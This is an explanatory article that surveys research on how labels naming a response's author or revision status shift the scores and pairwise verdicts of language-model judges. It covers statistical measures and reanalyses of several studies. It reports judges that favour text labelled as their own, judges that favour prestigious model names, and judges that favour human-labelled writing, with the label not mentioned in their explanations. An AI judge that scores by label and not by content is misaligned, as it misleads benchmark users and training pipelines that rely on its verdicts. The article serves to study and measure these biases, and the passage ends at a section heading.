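# How provenance and revision labels change the scores given by language-model judges

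## What are provenance and refinement labels, and how is their effect measured?

Developers and researchers now often use a language model as a *judge* of text. They give it a request, one or more responses and instructions for assessing them, and it returns a verdict. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write the judge's input as $P = (I, Q, R)$, where $I$ is the instructions, $Q$ the question and $R$ the response or responses. Real prompts often also include a statement about where a response came from. A *provenance label* names who or what wrote a response, such as a particular model, a human, an expert or an AI. A *refinement label* presents a response as revised, improved or polished, or as only a draft. Either kind of label may be true or false. Changing the label can change a judge's verdict even when the text stays the same, and this change in verdict is the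 *label effect*.

### What a judge returns

In *direct scoring*, the judge gives one response a number on a fixed scale. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three models for a score from 0 to 10, with one decimal place and no explanation. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) used a scale from 0 to 5 with written criteria and a pass mark of 4.0. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge receives two responses to the same request and picks one. Ye and colleagues prompted the judge to give a short explanation and then the letter A or B.

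A small bias can shift a score by a tenth of a point. A pairwise verdict either stays the same or flips, and when two answers are nearly tied, a shift that small is enough to flip it. Ye and colleagues consider scores easier to sway, because a judge without a reference answer has little to keep its scale consistent. That is plausible for small shifts in score, but a flipped verdict usually matters more to whoever uses the result.

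Benchmarks rank models by their scores from judges or by the share of comparisons they win. Developers also use pairwise verdicts as training data, marking the preferred response "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training makes the model more likely to write like the chosen one. If a label changed which response the judge preferred, it also affects what the model learns. Kapetanovic and colleagues list further uses, including content moderation and deciding whether a draft needs another revision. With a pass mark of 4.0, a fall from 4.1 to 3.9 sends the draft back. Popov points to Refine.ink, a refereeing start-up whose tool leading economics journals adopted in 2026 to check manuscripts before publication.

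### How labels get into prompts

An invented pairwise prompt without labels might run:

```
Question: Why does the sky look blue?
Response 1: Air scatters blue light more strongly than red light.
Response 2: Blue light has a short wavelength, so air scatters it most.
Which response is better? Reply with 1 or 2.
```

The labelled version has one more line, just before the final instruction:

```
Response 1 was written by a physicist. Response 2 was written by an AI model.
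```

For a refinement label, the extra line could be "Response 2 is a revised version." In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used similar sentences to attribute a response to a human author, a human expert in the field, a large language model or an unknown source. *BiasScope* (2026) gives sample refinement labels, such as a note that experts have polished the text or that it is the third improved draft. In the literature, "compassion fade" is the change in a judge's behaviour when a well-known model's name replaces an anonymous one, and "refinement-aware bias" is the change when the judge learns of a revision.

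Outside experiments, labels mostly arrive as by-products of how someone built the pipeline. A script that compares several systems may paste each output under the name of the model that produced it. The compassion-fade prompt of Ye and colleagues imitates this by putting the model's name wherever the anonymous prompt has "Assistant A", including in the instruction about how to announce the winner. Submission systems carry author fields. File names carry labels too, and Popov tested names such as "Document_from_Claude.md" along with the suffix "_v2". (The service through which he reached the models stripped the names from uploaded files, so he wrote them into the prompt as text.)

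Refinement labels come mainly from self-correction loops, in which a model drafts an answer, a judge scores it, the model revises it and the judge scores it again. Records of the earlier rounds can stay in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues reproduced these records as a short block containing the attempt number, a remark that the submission is a revision, and the previous round's score. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) defines refinement-aware bias more broadly, to include any reaction to revision history and not only reactions to a label. A history may include the earlier draft, which gives the judge more text to read as well as a claim about the text. Ye and colleagues therefore changed both the amount of text and the claim when they compared scores for a refined answer with and without its conversation history. The middle condition of Kapetanovic and colleagues adds only the remark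 that the submission is a revision, so it is much closer to a pure refinement label.

### The label swap

The basic experiment is the *label swap*, which exchanges or changes the labels on a set of texts while keeping the texts fixed. Because the same response appears under both labels, its quality, length and topic cannot explain a difference in its scores. They could explain a difference between responses labelled "human" and a separate set labelled "AI", since the human responses might be better, longer or on easier questions.

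For pairwise comparison, Marioriyad and colleagues ran each pair twice, with the responses in the same order. In one run, response 1 had label *a* and response 2 had label *b*; in the other, the labels were swapped. Many judges favour whichever response comes first, but this bias raises the count for response 1 in both runs, so it largely cancels out when the runs are compared.

Swapping two labels shows how much the verdicts differ, but not whether one label raised the verdict or the other lowered it. For that, the experimenter needs *blind evaluation* as a baseline, meaning the same judgement with all statements of authorship and revision removed. Without a baseline, the experimenter can also miss an effect that both labels share. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini agreed more with statements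 attributed to "a person" (by 0.67%) and to an "LLM" (by 0.6%) than with unattributed ones. A swap between those two labels would have shown almost no difference.

### Mean score shift

For direct scoring the natural measure is the average change in score. With $n$ texts, and with $\bar{s}_i$ standing for the average score of text $i$ over repeated runs,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar{s}_i^{\text{ label}} - \bar{s}_i^{\text{ no label}}\right).$$

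A positive $\Delta$ means that the label raised scores. Ye and colleagues instead report a relative error, $|1 - y_{\text{ref}}/y'_{\text{ref}}|$, which compares a refined answer's score when shown alone with its score when shown with its history. The absolute value removes the sign, so two judges can get the same figure even if the history raises one's scores and lowers the other's.

Judges give somewhat different scores when run twice on the same prompt, and the usual remedy is to run each text many times. This helps less than the large call counts suggest. Let $\sigma$ be the spread of scores between reruns of one text, $k$ the number of reruns per condition, and $\tau$ the spread of the true label effect from text to text. The standard error of $\Delta$ is then

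$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{nk}}.$$

More reruns shrink only the second term. If a label helps some texts and hurts others, only more texts will make the estimate of its average effect more precise. Popov's first study had four documents and 152 runs for each combination of judge, document and label. Changing one human name to another in the file name changed Gemini 4 Argon's marks by between −0.35 and +0.24, depending on the document. The average change of −0.05 has a standard error of 0.016 for those four documents, but roughly 0.12 if they stand for documents in general. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 192,000 calls on 20 texts and correctly computed their uncertainty by resampling the texts.

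### Robustness and consistency rates

For pairwise verdicts Ye and colleagues define two rates. The judge first gives a verdict $y$ on each item in a dataset $D$. It then gives two more, one on the identical prompt ($y_{\text{rand}}$) and one on the prompt with the label added ($\hat{y}$). With $\mathbb{I}$ equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\mathbb{I}(y^i = \hat{y}^i), \qquad \text{CR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\mathbb{I}(y^i = y^i_{\text{rand}}).$$

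The *robustness rate* (RR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the label is added. The *consistency rate* (CR) is the share that stay the same when the judge is rerun on the same input. The label's effect beyond noise is the difference, CR − RR. For example, if RR is 0.86 and CR is 0.90, 14% of verdicts change with the label, but 10% change on a rerun without it, so the effect beyond noise is 4 percentage points.

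Rerun noise can be large, especially where the judge is uncertain. Ye and colleagues found consistency rates of 0.97 or higher on factual questions and between 0.86 and 0.93 on preference data, where the two answers are closer in quality. Newer models have the same problem. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), only 11 of Claude Opus 5's 18 verdicts on flawed items matched across two runs, even though it rejected similar numbers of items, nine in the first run and eight in the second.

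The subtraction has a weakness that a little algebra brings out. Suppose that a judge picks response 1 with probability $p$ when there is no label and with probability $q$ when there is one, each run being independent of the others. Then

$$\text{CR} - \text{RR} = (2p - 1)(p - q).$$

When the judge strongly favours one response, with $p$ near 1, CR − RR is close to $p - q$, the actual size of the label's effect. It is zero when the judge has no preference ($p = 0.5$), even if the label moves the probability to 0.8. It turns negative when the label pushes the judge further towards the response it already favoured. CR − RR therefore tends to understate label effects on close decisions, where one would expect labels to matter most. It also doesn't show the direction of the effect.

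### Verdict shift

Swapping the labels on a pair of responses does show the direction of the labels' effect. Marioriyad and colleagues define the *verdict shift rate* as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. But their tables use that name for the difference between the two labellings in how often the judge picks response 1. The two measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

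Take 100 pairs. When response 1 carries the label "human" and response 2 the label "AI", the judge picks response 1 in 60 pairs. With the labels reversed it picks response 1 in 48. Sorting the pairs by both verdicts might give this:

| | Labels reversed: picks response 1 | Labels reversed: picks response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First labelling: picks response 1** | 39 | 21 | 60 |
| **First labelling: picks response 2** | 9 | 31 | 40 |
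| **Total** | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The *net shift* is 60 − 48 = 12 points, but 30 verdicts flipped, 21 of them following the "human" label and 9 going against it. A net shift of 12 points also sounds larger than it is, because the judge picked the human-labelled response in 60 + 52 = 112 of the 200 judgements, or 56%, compared with 50% for a judge indifferent to the labels.

Whether 12 points could be luck depends on the flips. The 70 pairs with the same verdict under both labellings contain no information about which label the judge favours. If it favours neither, each of the 30 flips is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss counted as +1 or −1. The sum of 30 such tosses has an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$. The observed sum is 12, so

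$$z = \frac{21 - 9}{\sqrt{21 + 9}} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 2.2,$$

a little beyond the conventional threshold of 1.96. Statisticians know this as McNemar's test. With the small-sample correction that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies, $(|b - c| - 1)^2/(b + c)$, where $b$ and $c$ are the two kinds of flip, the statistic is 4.03 against a threshold of 3.84. The exact version in *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which works directly from the coin-toss probabilities, gives a p-value of about 0.04. All three versions put the result just over the line.

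If a paper reports only the totals, 60 and 48, readers can't tell how many verdicts flipped. The number could be any even number from 12 to 92. With 12 flips, all in one direction, $z$ is 3.5 and the label effect is hard to doubt. With 92, $z$ is 1.25 and the shift could easily be chance. Many disagreements can leave only a small net difference in practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), which compares models, not labels, reports two models that differed in correctness on 241 items of a commonsense test but had total scores only one item apart.

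The flip count also needs careful interpretation, because some verdicts flip even when the judge is rerun with the same labels. On average, these flips are split evenly between the two directions, so they raise the flip count but leave the net shift roughly unchanged. A paper should report both measures, because the net shift estimates a consistent preference for one label, while the flip count, compared with that of a rerun, indicates how many individual verdicts were unreliable.

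### Label effect and text effect

Judges may also favour human or AI writing with no label in sight, because of its wording, structure or actual quality. This is the *text effect*: the difference in score caused by features of the text that depend on its true author, with labels absent or held equal. Separating it from the label effect takes a table that crosses true author with stated author. The scores here are invented:

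| | Stated author: human | Stated author: AI |
|---|---|---|
| **True author: human** | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| **True author: AI** | 6.9 | 6.5 |

Changing only the label (reading across a row) shifts the score by 0.4 points, and changing only the text (reading down a column) shifts it by 0.5. An evaluation that uses only true labels fills just two cells, 7.4 and 6.5. It finds a gap of 0.9 but can't separate the label's effect from the text's, however much data it collects. The same problem affects measurements of self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than other evaluators do, when the judge can see its own name on them.

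With three authors, the table of actual authors and labels has nine cells. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten blog posts. All three models then judged the posts without labels, with true labels and under two rotations of false labels. Together, the true labels and the two rotations put every name on every model's posts, filling all nine cells.

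The label may also work differently on different texts. If the AI-written text scored 6.5 under both labels, the "human" label would be worth 0.4 points on human writing and nothing on AI writing, and an average label effect of 0.2 would describe neither. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, allow for this with a regression,

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_L \cdot \text{label} + \beta_A \cdot \text{actual} + \beta_{LA} \cdot (\text{label} \times \text{actual}),$$

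plus terms for the severity of each judge and the general standing of each item. Here $\beta_L$ captures the label effect, $\beta_A$ the text effect and $\beta_{LA}$ any dependence of one on the other. Their items were sets of 20 story ingredients that models had picked from a common pool of 200, so there was no prose style for a judge to react to, and the labels read "your own selection" or "another language model". Before adding labels they paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that the same judge had scored almost equally in blind evaluation. This makes for a clean estimate of $\beta_L$. It also pushes $\beta_A$ towards zero by construction, so their near-zero $\beta_A$ confirms that the matching worked and is no evidence that text effects are small in general.

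## Does naming the model that wrote a response change its score?

Chae and colleagues used labels that named no particular model. Saraf and colleagues used real model names and report much larger effects, with changes of up to 50 percentage points in how often a judge voted a text the best. Their judges were ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, all much less capable than the models of 2026. Each model wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. The models then voted for the best of the three posts on each title and rated all 30 posts from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The first set of false labels attributed ChatGPT's posts to Gemini, Gemini's to Claude and Claude's to ChatGPT. The second set rotated the names the other way.

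### Votes and ratings under false names

Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels and 60% with true labels. When the same posts were labeled as Gemini's, Claude chose them 18.5% of the time. The table gives all of Claude's votes, in percent. Saraf and colleagues state most of these numbers, and the rest follow because the three shares add up to 100.

| Posts written by | No labels | True labels | First false labelling | Second false labelling |
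|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 46.7 | 60.0 | 54.2 or 25.3, as "ChatGPT" | 18.5, as "Gemini" |
| ChatGPT | 43.3 | 40.0 | 20.5, as "Gemini" | 56.0, as "Claude" |
| Gemini | 10.0 | 0.0 | 25.3 or 54.2, as "Claude" | 25.5, as "ChatGPT" |

The name Gemini can't be the only cause of the fall from 60% to 18.5%. In the same labelling, ChatGPT's posts were given the name Claude, and every vote gained by one post is lost by another. Because the experiment always moved all three names at once, it can't show how much each contributed.

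Two cells hold two numbers because Saraf and colleagues attribute the figure of 54.15% both to Claude's posts labelled ChatGPT and to Gemini's posts labelled Claude. The choice between these readings changes how much the name appears to matter. On the first reading, posts labelled Claude averaged 47% of the votes over the three labelled conditions and posts labelled Gemini averaged 13%, a spread of 34 points. Sorting the same votes by true author gives 44% for Claude's posts and 17% for Gemini's, a spread of 27 points, so the text mattered nearly as much as the name. On the second reading, the spread is 44 points by name and only 12 by true author.

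Saraf and colleagues conclude that the name matters more than the text, which fits the second reading much better. But under the same labelling, ChatGPT gave 53% of its votes to Claude's posts when they carried the name ChatGPT, which makes the first reading somewhat more likely. Without the disputed figure, the largest changes are about 41 points. These are Claude's fall from 60% to 18.5% and the rise in Gemini's votes for ChatGPT's posts, from 19.4% under the name Gemini to 60.7% under the name Claude.

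The ratings moved much less than the votes, by at most 12 percentage points, or 1.2 points on the original scale. Informativeness moved most and conciseness hardly at all. Saraf and colleagues take this to mean that choosing the best text is more open to bias than rating in detail, but it may only mean that votes and ratings use different units. Suppose a judge finds two posts equally good on average, but the gap between them varies across titles with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the ten-point scale. Each post then wins half the votes. If a label adds 0.5 points to one post, that post wins unless it would otherwise have trailed by more than 0.5 points. If the gaps follow a normal curve, it wins on 84% of titles. The same bias then moves the ratings by 5 percentage points and the votes by 34. Near-ties were probably common in the real data too, since one of the experimenters read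 all the posts and found them hard to rank.

### Weak points in the evidence

Saraf and colleagues used only ten titles and report no significance tests. Each judge must have voted several times on each title, because ten single votes could only give multiples of 10%. The paper doesn't state the number of votes. A total of 150, or fifteen per title, would fit shares such as 46.7%, 45.3% and 12.0%, but not 54.15%. Repeated votes don't add titles. If a judge's votes on one title mostly agree with each other, the fall from 60% to 18.5% means the judge's choice changed on about four of the ten titles. Four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. All three judges marked Claude's posts down when the posts carried the name Gemini, which is some evidence against chance, though the three were reading the same posts.

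One of Saraf and colleagues' main findings seems to rest on a mistaken number. They write that Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels and that this collapsed to 11.3% under true labels. Elsewhere they put the unlabelled share at 12.0%. Gemini's shares only add up to 100 if 12.0% is for its own posts and 45.3% is for ChatGPT's. So Gemini rarely chose its own posts even without labels, and true labels lowered that share by only 0.7 percentage points.

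The text is also inconsistent with the figure captions. According to the caption, Claude's posts carried the name ChatGPT in the first false labelling, so there were no "Claude-as-Gemini" posts in that condition, yet the text describes Gemini's preference for them.

This confusion matters for the claim that judges "consistently favored outputs they believed to be their own". In the first false labelling, ChatGPT's posts carried Gemini's name. Gemini gave them 19.4% of its votes, down from 45.3% without labels, so it favoured the posts less when they were labelled as its own. ChatGPT's votes also give the claim little support, since it gave Claude's posts about 54% under the name Claude and 53% under the name ChatGPT. A shared ranking of names, with Claude above Gemini, explains these votes better than self-preference does.

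### Revealing the true names

Koo, Lee and colleagues tested judges with model names as early as 2023, in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They had sixteen models answer 50 questions and then compare the answers in pairs. The judges first saw the answers under aliases such as "System Star" and "System Square", and then under the models' real names. The paper calls this test "compassion fade", a psychological term for the weakening of empathy as the number of identifiable people grows, though the test keeps little of that meaning.

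Each judge compared every pair of responses in both orders. To measure how often position decided the verdict, Koo and colleagues counted how often the judge picked the first response both times and how often it picked the last both times. Under aliases, GPT-4 picked the first both times on 17% of pairs and the last both times on 6%. Under real names, these rates rose to 46% and 33%, so swapping the order changed GPT-4's choice on 79% of pairs, up from 23%.

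That result is odd if GPT-4 was favouring famous names, because it would then have chosen the same name in either position and contradicted itself less often. The figures show that real names changed GPT-4's verdicts, but not that any name benefited. Koo and colleagues concede that random names might have had a similar effect, and they did not include invented names as a control.

The same problem affects their figures for self-preference. GPT-4 preferred its own answers in 78% of cases under aliases and in 6% under real names. This drop may not show a bias against its own name, because if position decided 79% of the comparisons, GPT-4 could have consistently preferred any answer in at most about 21% of them. The rate for Koala, a small open model, rose from 48% to 86%, though Koala often failed to return a valid verdict.

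Ye and colleagues adopted the term but tested something simpler, whether the verdict changes when the judge is given the models' true names. They tested six judges on 439 pairs of answers from preference datasets. The table compares each judge's consistency rate with its robustness rate once the names were added.

| Judge | Consistency | Robustness | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 90.6% | 86.2% | 4.4 |
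| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 85.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 86.8% | 5.7 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 83.5% | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 87.5% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 87.7% | 2.7 |

Naming the models therefore changed 0 to 6 percentage points more of the verdicts than noise alone did. With 439 pairs, each difference has a standard error of up to about 2.5 points, so the smallest could easily be zero. Other additions to the prompt had much larger effects. In a smaller test of 150 pairs, Ye and colleagues told the judges that most people preferred one of the answers, and robustness fell to between 61% and 79%.

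### Why one effect is so much larger

The results of Ye and colleagues and of Saraf and colleagues differ roughly tenfold at their extremes, partly because one experiment used only true names. A model with a good reputation tends to write the better answer, so its true name often pushes towards a verdict the judge would have reached anyway.

Suppose a judge picks the stronger model's answer 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), and a prestigious name triples an answer's odds of being picked. If the stronger model has the prestigious name, showing the true names raises the odds to 27 to 1, or 96%. Swapping the names lowers them to 3 to 1, or 75%. The previous section's formula, consistency minus robustness, gives an effect of −5 points for the true names and +12 for the swapped ones, even though the prestigious name triples the odds in both cases. A result near zero, like GPT-4 Turbo's, is therefore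 compatible with a real preference for certain names.

Saraf and colleagues found the same contrast within one experiment. Compared with no labels, true labels raised Claude's votes for its own posts by 13 points and Gemini's votes for them by 15. Labeling those same posts as Gemini's lowered Claude's votes by 28 points and Gemini's by 24.

The studies also used different texts. Without labels, Claude split its votes 47 to 43 between its own posts and ChatGPT's, so even a small label effect could change its choice for many titles. Ye and colleagues used pairs from datasets that marked one answer as preferred and the other as rejected. Those answers are also fairly close in quality, but around 90% of verdicts stayed the same on a rerun, so most were fairly stable before any name was added.

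The prompt may also have mattered. Ye and colleagues told their judges "Do not favor certain names of the assistants" and asked for a short explanation before the verdict. The same instruction appeared in the anonymous condition, where the judges saw no model names. If it worked at all, it made the measured effect of names smaller than it would be without the warning. Saraf and colleagues print the prompt for writing the posts but not the one for judging them. Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap.

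### Tests on models of 2026

The judges in those experiments are now old. Popov tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, putting a model's name in the file name. On a 10-point scale, Sol scored his four human-written documents 0.04 points lower when they carried its own brand than when they carried the two rival brands. Sonnet scored its own brand 0.10 points lower, and Argon scored its own 0.05 points higher.

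Sonnet's average combines large effects in opposite directions. Compared with the rival names, the name Claude lowered the score of a book extract by 0.56 points and that of an overview of junior chess by 0.49, but raised the score of an exam answer by 0.75. Whether a name raises or lowers this judge's score seems to depend mostly on the text.

A human had written all four documents, so every model's name on them was false. Popov then had models from the three companies write 90 texts from 30 briefs. Argon scored its own texts 0.16 points higher under its own name than under rival names, and it favored its own name in 28 of the 30 briefs. The other two judges scored their own texts 0.02 points higher under their own names, a difference that could be chance for Sonnet. Popov also estimated how much of the score variation caused by all his file names, including the human ones, was the same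 from text to text. On these 90 texts, it was a little over 60% for Sol and Argon but about 18% for Sonnet, so an average correction for each label would do little for Sonnet's scores.

Saraf and colleagues report a maximum effect on ratings of 12 percentage points, or 1.2 points on Popov's scale. Popov notes that his average effects are smaller, at 0.1 to 0.2 points. But his largest gap between two labels on one document is 0.85 points, from Sonnet, so the two experiments' results are closer than his comparison suggests. A file name is also a weaker cue than a sentence naming the author, since a file "from Claude" might only have passed through Claude.

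The effect of the file name also depended on how the file reached the judge. On the exam answer, Sonnet's average mark rose by 0.69 points, from 3.56 with a neutral file name to 4.25 with Claude's. Popov then changed only the software around the judge. When he ran the test through Claude itself, with an Opus model starting the Sonnet judges, the average was 5.57 with the neutral name and 5.58 with Claude's. With real uploaded files, it fell from 4.77 with the neutral name to 4.49 with Claude's. He describes this check as exploratory, and it covers one judge and one document.

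*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested true names on recent models in a medical experiment. Eight judges assessed eight candidate answers to each of 200 questions, first without names and then with each answer under its model's name. Self-preference mostly fell slightly when the names were shown. On the experiment's own measure, it went from 2.98 to 2.90 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.78 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the fall for Claude Opus remained significant after correction for testing eight judges. These changes are small, like those Ye and colleagues found, and call for the same caution because true names tend to agree with the texts. The measure also tracks only how a judge treats its own answers, so names could have changed how the other seven scored relative to one another without affecting it.

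### Own name or good name?

When the judge is Claude, it may favour a response labelled "Claude" because the label names the judge itself, or because Claude has a good reputation. Chae and colleagues criticise Saraf and colleagues' experiment because labels with real names can't separate these two explanations. Chae and colleagues removed reputation by using the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". All ten of their judges, models from 2025 and 2026, scored the same items higher under the first label, by an average of 0.43 points on a 7-point scale.

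Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the judges most affected by the labels. Its scores were 0.30 points higher with the label "your own" and 0.34 lower with "another language model" than with no label. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, had marked posts down when they carried the name Gemini. The two results could both be right if judges favour work labelled as their own but Gemini's name had a poor enough reputation to outweigh that. Gemini 3.1 Pro may instead behave differently from the older model, as Gemini 4 Argon's small bonus for its own name suggests.

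When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on full research proposals, the "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

*Value Leakage* (2026) describes a more direct test of reputation. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 chose between answers labelled with the names of four models, and also rated from 0 to 100 how well they expected each model to do the task. A judge that used the names only as a guide to quality should choose the ones it rated highest. On everyday chat questions, Claude Opus 4.7 rated Claude 3 Opus below GPT-4o but chose answers labelled Claude 3 Opus more often. GPT-5.4 rated Claude 3 Opus slightly above GPT-4o, but in an agentic task it chose GPT-4o more often. Both judges leaned towards their own company's model despite their ratings, so reputation as the judges rated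 it can't explain these choices. This doesn't prove company loyalty, because the ratings may not reflect what drives a judge's choices.

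## Do judges prefer responses labelled as human or expert work to those labelled as AI?

In most experiments, judges prefer responses labelled as human or expert work, but the size of the preference varies widely. The labels "human" and "AI" name no company, so brand loyalty can't explain a preference between them. Swapping these labels shifted one judge's choices between short stories by 45 percentage points. When judges rated their agreement with opinion statements, their ratings under the two labels differed by less than one point. The labels also had hardly any effect on three recent models when they checked the logic of news comments.

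### Answers and stories under four labels

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They labelled each text as the work of a human, a human expert, an LLM or an unknown source. People had written all the texts, so the "LLM" label was always false. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair under both labellings.

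The table gives the net shifts in percentage points. A positive number means that the judge favoured the label named first.

| Judge and texts | Human over LLM | Human over unknown | LLM over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ELI5 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ELI5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, LitBench | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LitBench | 22 | 6 | 5 |

GPT-4o also compared "expert" with "unknown" on ELI5, with a net shift of 18 points.

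In their 2026 extension, Marioriyad and colleagues tested the label "human" against "LLM" with six judges. On LitBench, Gemma 3 27B shifted 45 points towards the human label, which means it picked the human-labelled story in 72.5% of its judgements. The shift was 25 points for both Qwen3 235B and Claude 3 Haiku, 16 for GPT-4o, 11 for Llama 3 70B and 7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On ELI5, Qwen3 shifted by 7 points, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 each shifted by 6, which corresponds to picking the human-labelled answer 53% of the time.

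When labels dated one text to 2025 and the other to 1950, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted towards the newer text by 30 points on ELI5 and only 16 on LitBench. The human and AI labels mattered less on ELI5, perhaps because a factual answer gives the judge more to check, but that can't be true of labels in general.

None of the judges' explanations in the 2025 experiments mentioned who had supposedly written the text, and at most 2% did in the extension.

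### How much of the ranking could be chance?

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank the labels in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. The evidence that judges rank human above LLM is good, at least for stories, but the evidence that they rank expert first and unknown last is thin.

The papers report only net shifts, not the number of verdicts that flipped, but the smallest shifts are not statistically significant whatever that number was. A net shift of 4 points in 100 pairs needs at least four flips towards the same label. If those were the only flips, chance would produce a result this lopsided one time in eight. For a 5-point shift with only five flips, it would be one time in sixteen. Any further flips must come in opposing pairs to leave the net shift unchanged, and these weaken the evidence. All the shifts for "LLM" over "unknown" in the table are 4 or 5 points, so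 none of them alone reaches the usual threshold of one in twenty. A 6-point shift reaches it only if exactly six verdicts flipped, all in the same direction.

The larger shifts on stories are much less likely to be due to chance. GPT-4o picked story 1 in 78 pairs when that story had the human label and in 62 when it had the LLM label. Only the 22 pairs in which it picked story 2 under the first labelling could have flipped to story 1, so with a net shift of 16, at most 22 verdicts flipped to story 1 and 38 flipped to story 2. Even in that worst case, $z = 16/\sqrt{60} \approx 2.1$. The same reasoning gives a $z$ of at least 2.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and $z$ is at least 4.5 for Gemma even if every verdict flipped.

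The small shifts are all in the same direction, which is some evidence that they aren't just noise. But the labels don't seem to have fixed values on a single scale. If they did, Gemini 2.5 Flash's shifts of 22 points for human over LLM and 5 points for LLM over unknown would add up to roughly 27 points for human over unknown, but the actual shift was 6.

The totals behind the table also show a larger effect that doesn't appear in the net shifts. Averaged over both arrangements of the labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the first story 82% of the time when the labels were "human" and "unknown", 72% when they were "human" and "LLM", and 55.5% when they were "LLM" and "unknown". A preference for one label can't easily explain these differences, because each average covers both arrangements. If all the runs used the same 100 pairs, mentioning an LLM anywhere in the prompt changed many verdicts,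 whichever story had the label. GPT-4o's averages on stories stayed at 70% or 71%, but on ELI5 they fell by about ten points when one of the labels was "LLM".

The order of the top two labels, "expert" above "human", rests on one judge, GPT-4o, and one dataset. GPT-4o never compared the two labels directly. Its verdicts shifted by 18 points for expert over unknown and by 7 for human over unknown. If about 30 verdicts flipped in each comparison, the 11-point difference has a standard error of roughly 8. The expert label probably helped, but it's unclear whether it helped more than the human one.

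GPT-4o's preference for "human" over "LLM" on ELI5 is 4 points in the first paper and 6 in the extension, although both used settings meant to make the judge's output repeatable. Much of the ranking depends on gaps not much bigger than this two-point difference.

### Queneau against GPT-4

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 models to compare exercises from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. Queneau's book retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles, and the study used 30 of them in Barbara Wright's English translation. For each pair, the judges chose the version that matched the style better. Each person saw only one condition (no labels, true labels or reversed labels), while the models saw all three. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

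| Labels | People | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 points and the judges' by 34.3. All 13 judges shifted more than people did on average, with Llama 4 Maverick shifting least and GPT-3.5 Turbo most.

The original labels differed in more than whether the author was human or AI, because the human one named Queneau, a celebrated writer, and the AI one used the word "generated". Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the judges with "AI-authored" against "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human". The shifts were of similar size both times. This is better evidence that the human/AI distinction itself affects scores than Marioriyad and colleagues provide, since their labels used "written" for humans and "generated"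 for everything else.

The published margins of error, about 3 points either way on each percentage, match a calculation that treats every answer as independent. But the answers covered only 30 exercises, and each judge answered each question three times, so the real uncertainty is larger. It is unlikely to overturn the main result, because all the judges shifted in the same direction, and when Haverals and Martin left out any one exercise, the judges' shift was still at least 2.3 times the people's.

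A second study replaced GPT-4 with 14 models, each of which wrote all 30 exercises and also judged every model's versions against Queneau's. The judges chose the AI version 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels. The shift between true and reversed labels was 25.8 points overall and ranged from −6.7 to 70 points across combinations of judge and writer. Each combination covers only 30 exercises, so −6.7 points is a net change of two verdicts, which is no evidence that a judge prefers AI labels.

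Haverals and Martin showed each judge the same texts under true and reversed labels, and the judge changed its choice of text in 32.5% of cases. Given the net shift of 25.8 points, about 29% of verdicts flipped towards the human label and 3% flipped away from it.

That ratio allows a rough estimate of the flip counts missing from Marioriyad and colleagues' papers. If their judges flipped in the same proportions, a shift of 6 points would come from about eight flips, seven of them in one direction. A split that uneven would occur by chance 7% of the time. A shift of 16 points would come from about twenty flips, eighteen of them in one direction, which would almost never occur by chance.

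### When the text breaks the rules

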